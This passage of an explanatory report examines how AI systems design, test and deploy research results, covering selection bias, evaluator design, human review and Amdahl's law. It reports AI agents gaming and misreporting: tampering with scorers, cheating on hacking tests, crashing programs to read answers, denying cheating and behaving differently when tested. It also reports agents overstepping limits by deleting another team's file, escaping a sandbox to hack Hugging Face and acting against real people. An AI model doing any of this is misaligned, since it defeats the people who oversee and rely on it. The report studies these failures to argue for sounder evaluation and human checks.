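For an automated research system, accepting a bad paper is a worse mistake than rejecting a good one, because the system may build on whatever passes. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 papers and 100 of them deserve acceptance. At its 2025 error rates, the AI reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the bad ones, so only 15% of the accepted papers would be good. Reviewers with the human error rates would accept 48 good papers and 153 bad ones, or 24% good. Neither filters well, but the AI reviewer accepts three times as many bad papers.

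Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers written by people, but then used it to grade papers written by The AI Scientist. The grades rose with newer language models and with more computing power per paper, and the link with newer models was statistically very strong. This shows that newer models write papers that this reviewer grades higher. The papers probably also got better, but only three of them went to outside human reviewers.

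An AI judge can also change when it is part of the training loop. Huxiu describes Meta-Rewarding, a training method in which an AI model also judges the quality of AI judgements. In this role, the model gradually came to favour high scores.

### Why the winner is usually worse than its score

Even when nobody tries to cheat an automatic test, its results will mislead if the search is large enough, because every test contains some error. A computer may happen to run a little faster during one measurement, or the test lists may happen to suit one sorting routine. For a single candidate, luck is as likely to lower the score as to raise it. But picking the highest score among a thousand candidates favors those that were lucky, so the winner's score tends to overstate how good it is.

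A simple model shows the size of the effect:

```
score   = quality + error
quality : average 0, variance 1
error   : average 0, variance 1, unrelated to quality
```

Variance measures how widely numbers are spread. Quality and error both follow the standard bell curve, which has a variance of 1. They are unrelated, so their variances add up, and the scores have a variance of 2. The scores' standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, is the square root of 2, about 1.41.

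The highest of 1,000 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1.41, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average half of the winning score is luck, and the winner's expected true quality is only about 2.3.

| Candidates tested | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
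|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

In this model, searching more produces better designs, but only half of the apparent improvement is real, and the gap between the winner's score and its quality grows as the search expands. An engineer who compares that score with a single measurement of an existing design will tend to overrate the new one.

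If the system tests every candidate four times and averages the results, the variance of the error falls to a quarter, and the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate out of 1,000 rises from 2.3 to about 2.9. But averaging only reduces errors that change from one test to the next. If a simulator leaves out network delays, the resulting error recurs in every test and averaging doesn't remove it.

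In AIDE², Weco AI's system for rewriting a research agent, errors arise because the agent's search takes a different course on each run and the measurement of its final solution also varies. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a rewrite that scored well by luck could become the basis for all later ones and misdirect the rest of the search. The final agent contained a rule against lucky scores, which penalised each solution by its distance from the median of the best ones. When the researchers replayed the rule on later runs, the penalty left the ranking unchanged, so it never affected which solution the agent picked.

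The model also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare, and cheating breaks that assumption. A candidate that finds a hole in the evaluator may get a perfect score with no quality whatsoever, and the search will select it as soon as it turns up. Suppose that one candidate in 10,000 cheats in a way that the evaluator misses. The probability that a search of 20,000 candidates contains at least one is

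```
1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−2) ≈ 86%
```

For a search of 1,000 candidates, it would be just under 10%. The calculation treats candidates as independent, which they aren't in a design loop, because a cheating program that gets the top score is likely to become the parent of many others.

### Reward hacking in practice

Reward hacking means scoring well on the evaluator without achieving what it was meant to measure. It is much older than language models. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that used rules of thumb and could invent, change and rate them. It won a national tournament for a game of space battles that year and again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules. According to Huxiu, Lenat found that one of its highest-rated rules had discovered nothing important. Whenever another rule made a discovery, this one added its own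 name to the list of discoverers, which raised its rating almost to the maximum.

Today's agents have more ways to cheat, because they can read files, run commands and often search the internet. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment much like the sorting example, in which four leading models had to write a sorting program. In some versions, the requirements were impossible to meet. The agents often tampered with the evaluation to pass, in some cases after the instructions had explicitly forbidden it. Many also wrote that this was dishonest.

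Cheating can occur alongside real progress. Anthropic gave nine automated researchers the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker AI model trains a stronger one without holding it back. The score is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days of tuning existing methods. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. They also found ways to reward-hack that Anthropic's staff had not anticipated, so someone had to check which gains were real.

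How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The security startup Gray Swan compared 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published on 1 December 2026, by the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 at 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst, at 62.8%. Models from the same company can also differ widely. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

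Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the definition covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. This is a different problem from a chip design that fools a simulator, so the rates don't carry over directly to design loops, but they do suggest how good an evaluator has to be. If 0.8% of candidates cheated, the evaluator would have to catch about 99% of them to reduce the undetected share to the one in 10,000 assumed above.

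Cheating can inflate scores on tests of hacking skills, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. For *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), the security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 such tasks and audited every run. When not warned against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks honestly. More than a third of the passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the testing software. Cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

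Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by NIST that found it in 0.3% of the records from a similar benchmark, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The models and conditions differed, so the rates can't be compared directly, but a low rate may partly reflect a less thorough audit.

Telling the models not to cheat helped only partly. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and in some cases a warning made four models cheat more. The models also changed their methods, searching the internet less and probing the test system more.

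The UK's AISI found lower rates of cheating in its own hacking tests in July 2026. The Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives the rates of attempted cheating, successful or not, for five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Most of the models would not admit to it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Reading the models' written reasoning didn't reveal every case either, and AISI has people check the runs before it publishes results.

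The wording of a task can encourage cheating. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. Cheating also spreads between agents, but these agents had not yet seen any other agent's work. Agents in a design loop get much the same message, since the loop keeps whatever passes.

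### When an AI model recognises the test

A test can mislead if the product behaves differently when it is being tested. A sorting routine runs the same way in a test as in a payroll system, but in 2015 regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas an AI model can work out from its instructions and surroundings that it is probably being tested, even if nobody designed it to. This matters most in AI laboratories, where the design loop may be producing the next model.

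AI models often recognise when they are being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) notes that models frequently say so, speculate about the test's purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response.

There is some evidence that one recent model cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness (peralice, 2026)* describes giving two versions of Claude a task that tempts them to take a forbidden shortcut. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour barely changed the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%, but cut that of Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7%. The writer calls the results very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work and a single task.

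The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tasks that the few runs marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the grader. The grader was right, because the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. The model also exploited a flaw in the scoring method of a separate programming task.

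By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen at OpenAI found that all six models they studied handled warnings and restrictions worse in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its idea of the test's purpose mattered. The correct purpose and a wrong one moved its results substantially in opposite directions. For instance, a model might mistake a warning for a puzzle to get around when the testers wanted to see whether it would stop.

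Test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, and nobody can correct a score for it without knowing which. Low cheating rates such as Gray Swan's could partly reflect models recognising that they are being tested for cheating, but it would be just as premature to assume that they do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and real use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Monitoring real use captures the behaviour people want to know about, but only after the model is already at work. It may also be getting harder, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

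### Hidden tests and sealed evaluators

Engineers can address much of this by holding out some of the tests, so that the system can't see or optimise against them while searching, and by putting the evaluator where the system can't tamper with it. Huxiu argues for both measures, and for leaving people with the final veto.

A fresh test, used once and only on the winner, gives a fair estimate of the winner's quality because its luck on the first test doesn't carry over. A second check can also make undetected cheating much rarer, but only if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. If it catches 99% of the cheats that the first check misses, the share of candidates that cheat undetected falls from one in 10,000 to one in a million. The chance that a search of 20,000 candidates contains at least one undetected cheat then drops from 86% to about 2%.

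AIDE² offers limited support for using hidden scores to reduce reward hacking. Its agents saw only public scores, while hidden scores determined which rewrites of the agent were kept. Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection, writing small programs for graphics chips. The agents tried to make each program fast on its own, and the researchers then used the programs in training three neural networks to see how much of the speed remained. The starting agent's gains failed this test in 55% of 38 cases. The share fell to 39% for an agent from the middle of the run and 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for the agent that Weco's engineers had designed.

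With 38 cases, the final agent's lead over the human-designed one amounts to about three cases, which could easily be chance. The fall from 55% to 32% is more persuasive, though Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of the rewrites caused it. One candidate is an instruction in the final agent's prompts that reminds the model it will be scored on hidden data. The remaining 32% may be more important than the fall, because it means that almost a third of the apparent improvements still fell short in realistic use after eight days of selection on hidden scores.

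A hidden test gradually loses its advantage over an ordinary one if a laboratory checks every new version against it and keeps the versions that do well. AIDE² graded its rewrites on the same hidden tasks for the whole run and kept the best, so those grades were subject to the same selection effect as any other score.

Part of sealing off the evaluator is ordinary computer security. *AutoResearchClaw (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026)* describes an automated research system that lets its programs download software and data, then cuts off the network before the experiment starts. The programs report their results through a part of the system they can't modify. Another part stores every number the experiments produced, and the system rejects a paper if its results section contains a number that isn't in the store. This should stop the system from inventing results, but it can't detect when a real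 number comes from a badly designed experiment.

Information can leak even from a sealed evaluator, because the system being tested needs some feedback on its performance. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a case from a benchmark called the Meta-Agent Challenge. An agent that could not solve its task built a program that would crash and reveal the answers in its error messages, then read the messages and submitted the answers. An evaluator could return only a single number, but developers include error messages because they help agents fix honest mistakes.

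Some agents have escaped the test environment. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a security test. In a separate incident at AISI, agents with internet access took action against real people outside their task. AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests, then restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities (AISI, 2026)* describes these changes as one phase of continuing work. These agents were unusually good at hacking and were taking tests that called for it, so a system that improves sorting routines is much less likely to do the same, although the agents that design new AI models are among the most capable there are.

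The harder problem is that a hidden test can miss the same flaws as the visible one. If a simulator ignores network delays, no number of secret workloads run on it will reveal the problems those delays cause. In the AIDE² experiment, measuring the programs' speed alone didn't reveal the flaw, which appeared only when they ran inside real training. Hidden questions similarly don't prevent test awareness, because the model can still recognize that it is being tested.

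A-EVO Lab reports that an automated system noticed such a flaw by itself, at least in part. Its system for training AI models was pushing a development score to record highs while results on an external target stayed the same. The system then stopped looking for higher development scores and began to look for changes that improved the external target, even if they lowered the development score. This is a useful ability that a purely mechanical loop wouldn't have, but the system could detect the problem only because it had a second measure to compare with the first.

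## How winning designs are chosen and put to use

AI systems now have some part in deciding which ideas are worth testing and whether the winning design should go into a data centre, a chip or an app that millions of people use. A test score shows an engineer which candidate did best on that test, but it isn't enough to make either decision.

### Choosing the next step in research

Research consists largely of small choices. When a training run crashes, a researcher can inspect the data, change a setting or start again with a smaller model, and a bad choice can waste a day. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes a test of how well Claude makes such choices.

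The company reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude on open-ended problems. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. The company gave several Claude models the work up to each moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, then judged whether the researcher's step or the AI's was better.

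In 129 cases, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time, or in about 17 more cases. Each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the newer model is probably better, but by how much is uncertain.

Neither figure shows that Claude had caught up with the researchers, because Anthropic chose these moments for the researcher's mistakes, and any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. When the company repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestions came out ahead only about 20% of the time.

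A rough calculation shows what might happen if Claude made every such decision in the researcher's place. Let d be the share of decisions at which the researcher would have taken a detour:

```
share won by Claude = 0.64 × d + 0.20 × (1 − d)
```

If one in four of the researchers' decisions is a detour, Claude wins 31% of all decisions. It would reach 50% only if more than two thirds were detours. The formula is crude because it treats every decision as either a detour or a good choice and counts a narrow win the same as one that saves a week. Even so, it suggests that Claude is more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement. Researchers rarely recognize a detour at the time, though, so they still have to decide when to take Claude's advice.

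### A judge that knows how the story ended

A Claude model graded the suggestions of other Claude models, so it might have favoured them for resembling its own. Anthropic ran the test on the 127 good choices partly to check for this. The judge didn't always side with Claude on those choices, which rules out blanket favouritism but not a mild preference.

Hindsight is harder to rule out. The judge had the outcome of the researcher's step, but nobody had carried out Claude's suggestion. It was therefore comparing an untested suggestion with a step that had failed at the 129 detours, and with one that had worked at the 127 good choices. This difference could explain part of the gap between 64% and 20%, whatever the quality of Claude's suggestions.

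Hindsight can't easily explain why Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.5, since both were tested on the same moments. But a newer model might also write more persuasive proposals, and a judge that only reads them can't fully separate a good idea from a well-argued one. A stronger test would restart each session from the same point, follow both suggestions, and compare the results, but it would take far more computing power.

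Anthropic accepts that people are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It argues that this advantage may matter less than it seems, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. On that view, a model that chooses good next steps could eventually run an investigation by itself.

Good decisions at each step of a research project may not add up to a good overall direction. The automated researchers that scored 0.97 on weak-to-strong supervision designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Anthropic adds that the result "didn't transfer cleanly" to models of the size it sells. The agents had made excellent choices for the problem they were given, but someone still had to find out whether the answer was useful outside it.

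### From 374 ideas to ten

A company can rely less on judging ideas in advance if it can test many of them. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, does this with the software that decides which videos and offers its users see. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that proposes changes to this software, writes the code, tests it on live users and learns from the results. Kuaishou ran the system for three weeks on the app's main feed and in its local-services business.

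| Stage | Main feed | Local services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas proposed | 361 | 13 | 374 |
| Ideas approved | 100 | 6 | 106 |
| Changes built and launched as tests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Good enough for full release | 8 | 2 | 10 |

Near the start of the process, the system filters its own ideas, and a human reviewer then approves, revises, defers or rejects those on the shortlist. The reasons for the 268 rejections suggest that most ideas were rejected because of practical obstacles. In 64.7% of cases, another experiment was already using the setting that the idea would have changed, and in 14.5% the necessary data about users or videos wasn't available. Only 1.2%, or about three ideas, were rejected because the hypothesis was weak or the change looked risky or pointless. The other categories probably include some weak ideas too, because Kuaishou counted each rejection under a single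 reason and put conflicts over settings first.

The live tests at Kuaishou then eliminated 90 of the 100 changes that reached them. Kuaishou used measurement to make most of the choices that a senior engineer would otherwise make by judgement. The engineers were still better judges of a single idea, since 5.1% of theirs reached full release, compared with 2.7% of the system's. The system made up for this by running more experiments. Each of its three parallel "workers" kept about 12 going at a time, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much improvement per week as an engineer did.

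### Testing on live users

Kuaishou took several precautions when it let an AI system experiment on an app's users. The coding agent has to put each change behind a switch that is off by default, so the new code does nothing until the switch is turned on. The code then has to compile and pass a trial run. The system may alter only settings on an approved list, and each change goes to a small share of users before it reaches more. The release stops if monitoring shows that the app has become unstable.

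The change then goes through an A/B test, in which one group of users gets the new version and a similar group keeps the old one. An agent compares the two and recommends keeping the change, testing it for longer or discarding it. To be kept, a change must improve its main target by a minimum amount, and the improvement must be statistically significant. The agent also checks "guardrails", measurements that the change shouldn't make worse. A change that makes a guardrail much worse is blocked, but if the harm is moderate, a person reviews the change and can approve it if the gain is large enough.

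*AgentX* reports that the eight successful changes to the main feed together increased time spent in the app by 0.561%, and that the two changes to local services were worth more than 100 million yuan in annual revenue. Both totals are probably somewhat inflated by changes that did well in testing partly by chance. Even if none of the hundred changes had any effect, two or three would still look like improvements in a test at the customary 5% significance level. Kuaishou's minimum improvement size should exclude some of these.

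Testing on real users avoids the gaps of a simulator, but choosing what to measure is still a problem. Time spent in the app is valuable to Kuaishou, but it doesn't show whether people were glad to have spent it. Kuaishou's agents combine several business goals into one score, not just time in the app, but the company still sets those goals.

### Asking why a design won

A higher score isn't always enough in another part of AgentX, which develops new versions of Kuaishou's ranking models. Before each experiment, the system has to state how the change is supposed to work and which measurement would show it working. One experiment copied a component from a published model. The component adjusts each signal x using learned weights V:

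```
original:  x × tanh(V x)
repaired:  x × (1 + tanh(V x))
```

The tanh function turns any number into one between −1 and 1, and turns 0 into 0. Because V started out close to zero, the original component multiplied every signal by a number close to zero. This also blocked the training that should have adjusted V. The ranking model's accuracy still rose by 0.0003, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

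AgentX didn't record the component's initial accuracy gain as a success. It had stated beforehand that a working component would show activity during training, and the training logs showed almost none. An ordinary design loop would have kept the component and built on it. The repaired version starts by passing each signal through unchanged, which lets training proceed. It raised accuracy by 0.0022, about seven times the initial gain, and every step of the predicted explanation matched the logs.

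This rule helps guard against designs that win by luck. It takes little work to apply because fixed code reads the scores from the logs, which also means no AI model can misreport them. The rule works less well when nobody can say in advance how an improvement should come about. AlphaEvolve's search for ways to multiply matrices, for example, might have made no progress under it.

AgentX also rewrites the instructions of its own agents. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and adopts the new ones only if they score higher and pass a safety check. The check protects the requirements for human review, among other things, so the system may change how it comes up with ideas but isn't supposed to remove people from the process.

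### A scheduling rule, a kernel and a circuit at Google

Google has used AlphaEvolve's designs at three levels of its computing. The first one it deployed was a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. By May 2025 the rule had been running for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues report that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide, which would be equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million.

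Google didn't say in its announcement who approved the change, but it stressed that the rule is ordinary code that engineers can read, debug and predict. These qualities can matter more than a slightly better score when a company decides what to adopt. If jobs pile up in the wrong place, an engineer can read the rule and work out why, which is much harder with a neural network that makes the same decisions.

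AlphaEvolve also sped up kernels, small programs that carry out one heavily repeated calculation on a chip. It found a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into pieces, which sped up a kernel used in Gemini by 23% and cut the training time of Gemini, on which AlphaEvolve itself depends, by 1%. These figures suggest that the kernel had taken up only about a twentieth of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up another kernel, for an operation called attention, by up to 32.5%.

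The third design was an arithmetic circuit for Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU). Engineers describe circuits in a language called Verilog before manufacturing them. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for this circuit, which was already heavily optimised, and removed unnecessary bits. It is easy to remove the wrong bit, because one that makes no difference for millions of inputs can matter for one unusual number. Novikov and colleagues say that such a proposal must pass robust verification that the circuit still works correctly. Google then included the revised circuit in an upcoming TPU.

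### Graphics chips at AMD

OpenAI has since applied language models to larger parts of commercial chips. It announced in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* on 18 November 2026 that its models had improved its own Jalapeño chip, which runs AI models, and designs by the chipmaker AMD.

The work on Jalapeño began in early 2025, with models that are now old. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (ifeng, 2026) reports that the models redesigned adders, multipliers and other arithmetic circuits. One new multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that together the changes shrank the basic circuitry of the chip's vector unit by about 13% and of its matrix unit by about 10%. Engineers confirmed the improvements when they tested the manufactured chip.

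For AMD, the models rewrote code describing important blocks of its flagship graphics chip, which AMD had already optimised heavily. The best result was a 14% improvement in a combined measure of power, performance and area (PPA). AMD put some of the changes into a design it recently sent for manufacturing and added others to its production files for later versions. It also confirmed single-digit percentage improvements in important blocks of its next flagship processor for general computing.

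According to ifeng, 14% was the largest improvement among the blocks that OpenAI and AMD worked on, though the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, applies it to the whole graphics chip. Because the figure combines power, performance and area, it doesn't show whether a block became faster, smaller or less power-hungry. OpenAI says the work took under five months and would normally take about a year, while Ferreira's article calls it "allegedly" a year's work. OpenAI's claim compares the models with an estimate of how long engineers would have needed, not with a second team working on the same blocks.

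AMD's decision to adopt the changes is better evidence than the percentages, because a chipmaker commits its own money when it sends a design for manufacturing. AMD must have been fairly confident that the blocks still worked. It split the changes between its current design and later ones, which shows that a change can pass a test without being used immediately.

### A biology laboratory run through software

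In biology, testing a candidate means mixing real chemicals. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with machinery extracted from cells instead of living cells. The recipe combines this extract with DNA, salts, energy sources and other ingredients that affect one another, so the effect of any change is hard to predict.

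GPT-5 designed experiments for plates with 384 wells, each holding 20 millionths of a litre. A typical plate tested 78 mixtures four times each, alongside controls. Before each run, a program checked that the plate had the required controls and repeats, used permitted amounts and could be run by the robots. The program wasn't designed to check whether an experiment was worth doing. The robots then mixed the ingredients and measured how brightly the product, a fluorescent protein, glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

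After six rounds over six months, the best mixture produced protein for $422 a gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe. Two things brought the cost down by 40%:

```
published recipe:  $1,676 per litre ÷ 2.4 grams per litre  ≈ $698 per gram
new recipe:        $1,283 per litre ÷ 3.04 grams per litre ≈ $422 per gram
```

The new mixture cost about 23% less per litre than the published recipe and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Smith and colleagues took the published recipe's figures from the original study, so differences between the laboratories could explain part of the gap.

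People didn't have to approve each mixture, but they influenced the outcome in other ways. When early results varied too much between identical wells, Ginkgo's staff changed several stock solutions so that the robots could measure them more accurately. GPT-5 suggested more than 20 additional ingredients, and the staff bought those that were commercially available. After the third round, the staff switched to a different piece of DNA and improved the cell extract. GPT-5 then received internet access, data analysis tools and the paper describing the recipe it was trying to beat. Costs fell and yields rose sharply in the next round, but GPT-5's share of the improvement can't be determined because all these changes preceded the same round.

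Choosing a winner wasn't automatic either, because the ranking changed when the researchers retested promising mixtures in larger containers, where more oxygen reaches the reaction. The cheapest mixture yielded 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates. Another mixture, only slightly more expensive at $430 a gram, yielded 0.72 grams per litre in the plates. A chemist working with tubes would choose the first, but an automated laboratory using plates would get a much higher yield from the second.

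OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the experiment covered only one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee protocol improvements and ingredient handling. It also reports more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, whereas Smith and colleagues report 29,527 on 480. The discrepancy doesn't affect the winning recipe, but it shows that even simple figures in announcements need checking.

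### What it costs to take a decision back

In these cases, the AI systems generated and tested thousands of candidates without human approval. People intervened mostly when the next step would use scarce resources or be hard to undo.

| Design | Check before use | Undoing a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Google's scheduling rule | Automatic scoring, and code that engineers can read | Restore the old rule |
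| Kuaishou's app changes | People approve ideas and decide on borderline results | Turn off a switch |
| Google's TPU circuit | Verification that the circuit still works correctly | Edit the code, or make new chips once manufacturing has begun |
| AMD's graphics-chip blocks | AMD chooses which changes to send for manufacturing | The same |
| Ginkgo's protein mixtures | A program checks each plate, and people retest the best mixtures | Discard the mixture and prepare another |

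The clearest difference in how easily designs can be corrected after release is between software and manufactured products. A company can withdraw an app update within minutes, but it can't change the circuits in a chip it has already sold. In 1994, Intel had to offer replacements for Pentium processors that occasionally divided numbers wrongly because a table inside the chip had missing entries. Correcting the same error in software would have taken a few lines of code, but Intel set aside $475 million to deal with it.

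A simple formula shows why this should affect how carefully a company reviews a design:

```
expected loss = chance of a flaw × (harm before anyone notices + cost of undoing it)
```

Suppose that an app change and a chip design have both passed their automatic tests, and each still has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw. The app's flaw would do $20,000 of harm before anyone noticed and cost $1,000 to undo, so the expected loss is $210. The chip's flaw would do $1 million of harm and cost $20 million to undo, so the expected loss is $210,000. An expert review that costs $5,000 and catches half of all flaws would save about $105 on the app and $105,000 on the chip. These figures are invented, but they show that a review can be worth its price for one design and not for another, even when the automatic tests are equally reliable for both.

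In deciding how much freedom to give an AI system, the potential harm of a step matters at least as much as whether anyone can reverse it. Nobody can undo a wet-lab reaction, but a failed one in a tiny well does little harm. All the wells on Ginkgo's 480 plates would together hold less than four litres. GPT-5 could therefore choose thousands of mixtures freely. The same freedom would be dangerous in an experiment with a pathogen, where a single mistake could let it spread beyond the laboratory.

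Companies have begun to let AI share in the final check where mistakes are easy to correct. At Anthropic, a Claude model now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it can be merged. The company studied past incidents on its claude.ai website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. The checks in place at the time had missed all of those bugs, so the result supports adding an AI reviewer. But it doesn't show how many of the bugs that people catch the AI would have missed, so it's a poor argument for removing human reviewers.

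All of these accounts come from companies describing their own successes. They show that AI-generated designs can be good enough for real products, but not how often companies regretted adopting them. To learn this, a company would have to track its withdrawn designs as carefully as its winning ones.

Reversing a software change also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. Kuaishou can turn off a bad change, but it can't undo the hours users have already spent with it. A flawed training kernel is worse because engineers can replace it quickly, but that doesn't repair the models already trained with it. If the kernel introduced small errors into the calculations, those models stay damaged until someone retrains them.

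## How much faster research becomes

A five-day human review adds little time to a chip design that took a year. If AI cuts the design time to three weeks, the same review takes up a quarter of the project. The best argument for removing human review is that, as everything else speeds up, people become the slowest step and hold up agents that could be working on the next design.

### Amdahl's law

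Computer engineers have known this problem since the 1960s, when Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as the other parts allow. Amdahl's law puts a number on it:

```
S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)
```

Here S is how many times faster the whole process becomes, p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

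Take a project that used to last 100 days, with 80 days of designing, building and testing and 20 days of human review. If AI does the first part ten times faster, p is 0.8 and s is 10:

```
S = 1 / (0.2 + 0.8/10) = 1 / 0.28 ≈ 3.6
```

The project now takes 28 days, and people spend 20 of them reviewing. The table shows what the company could do next.

| Change | Design, building and testing | Review | Total | Speed-up |
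|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, people do everything | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| AI works ten times faster | 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
| AI works twenty times faster | 4 days | 20 days | 24 days | 4.2 |
| AI works ten times faster, review cut to 5% of the original time | 8 days | 5 days | 13 days | 7.7 |
| AI works ten times faster, no review | 8 days | 0 days | 8 days | 12.5 |

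Doubling the AI's speed saves four days, while cutting the review from 20 days to five saves 15. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the project more than five times faster if the review still took 20 days. A manager who sees these figures will want to shorten the review.

This has already happened at Anthropic, where human code review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. Staff also came up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue. The formula understates the difficulty in one respect, because it assumes the amount of material to review stays the same. If agents write eight times as much code and people read all of it at the same pace as before, the review takes eight times as long.

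But the formula also treats review as time that produces nothing. Suppose a flaw that slips through forces the company to repeat 100 days of work. Cutting the review from 20 days to five then saves time on average only if it raises the chance of such a flaw by less than 15 percentage points. For a flaw that forces 300 days of repeated work, the limit is five points. A company can also speed up the review without dropping it, for instance by having an AI model check routine changes so that people can concentrate on the risky ones.

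The tenfold speed-up in the example is an assumption. If AI makes the rest of the work only twice as fast, the project takes 60 days, and the 20 days of review are a much smaller problem. The case for dropping review therefore depends on how much faster AI makes research.

### Activity, output and progress

Companies publish many figures on how much AI speeds up research, and these figures measure three different things. Activity is how much the agents run. Output is what they produce, such as code, experiments or finished tasks. Progress is how much better the technology gets. In the sorting example, the agent running all night is activity, the two hundred versions of the routine are output, and the time the adopted version saves on real computers is progress. Activity can grow faster than output, and output can grow faster than progress.

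Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial outside the AI laboratories, in which the company gave 400 social scientists two free months of Claude Code. After six months, they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

The same study shows why random assignment mattered. Researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own produced more work than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated it higher. But productive researchers may simply be quicker to try new tools, so this comparison alone could give the agents too much credit. Six months is a short time to produce a research paper, so the extra projects may still lead to extra papers.

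In a survey reported in *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), 98% of the scientists who responded expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks sooner. The paper also studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, they followed up about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checks or changes, and did so more often when the task required more expertise. In line with Amdahl's point, Liao and colleagues warn that faster work on some tasks may do little for science if other essential tasks stay slow.

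### What OpenAI's agents finish

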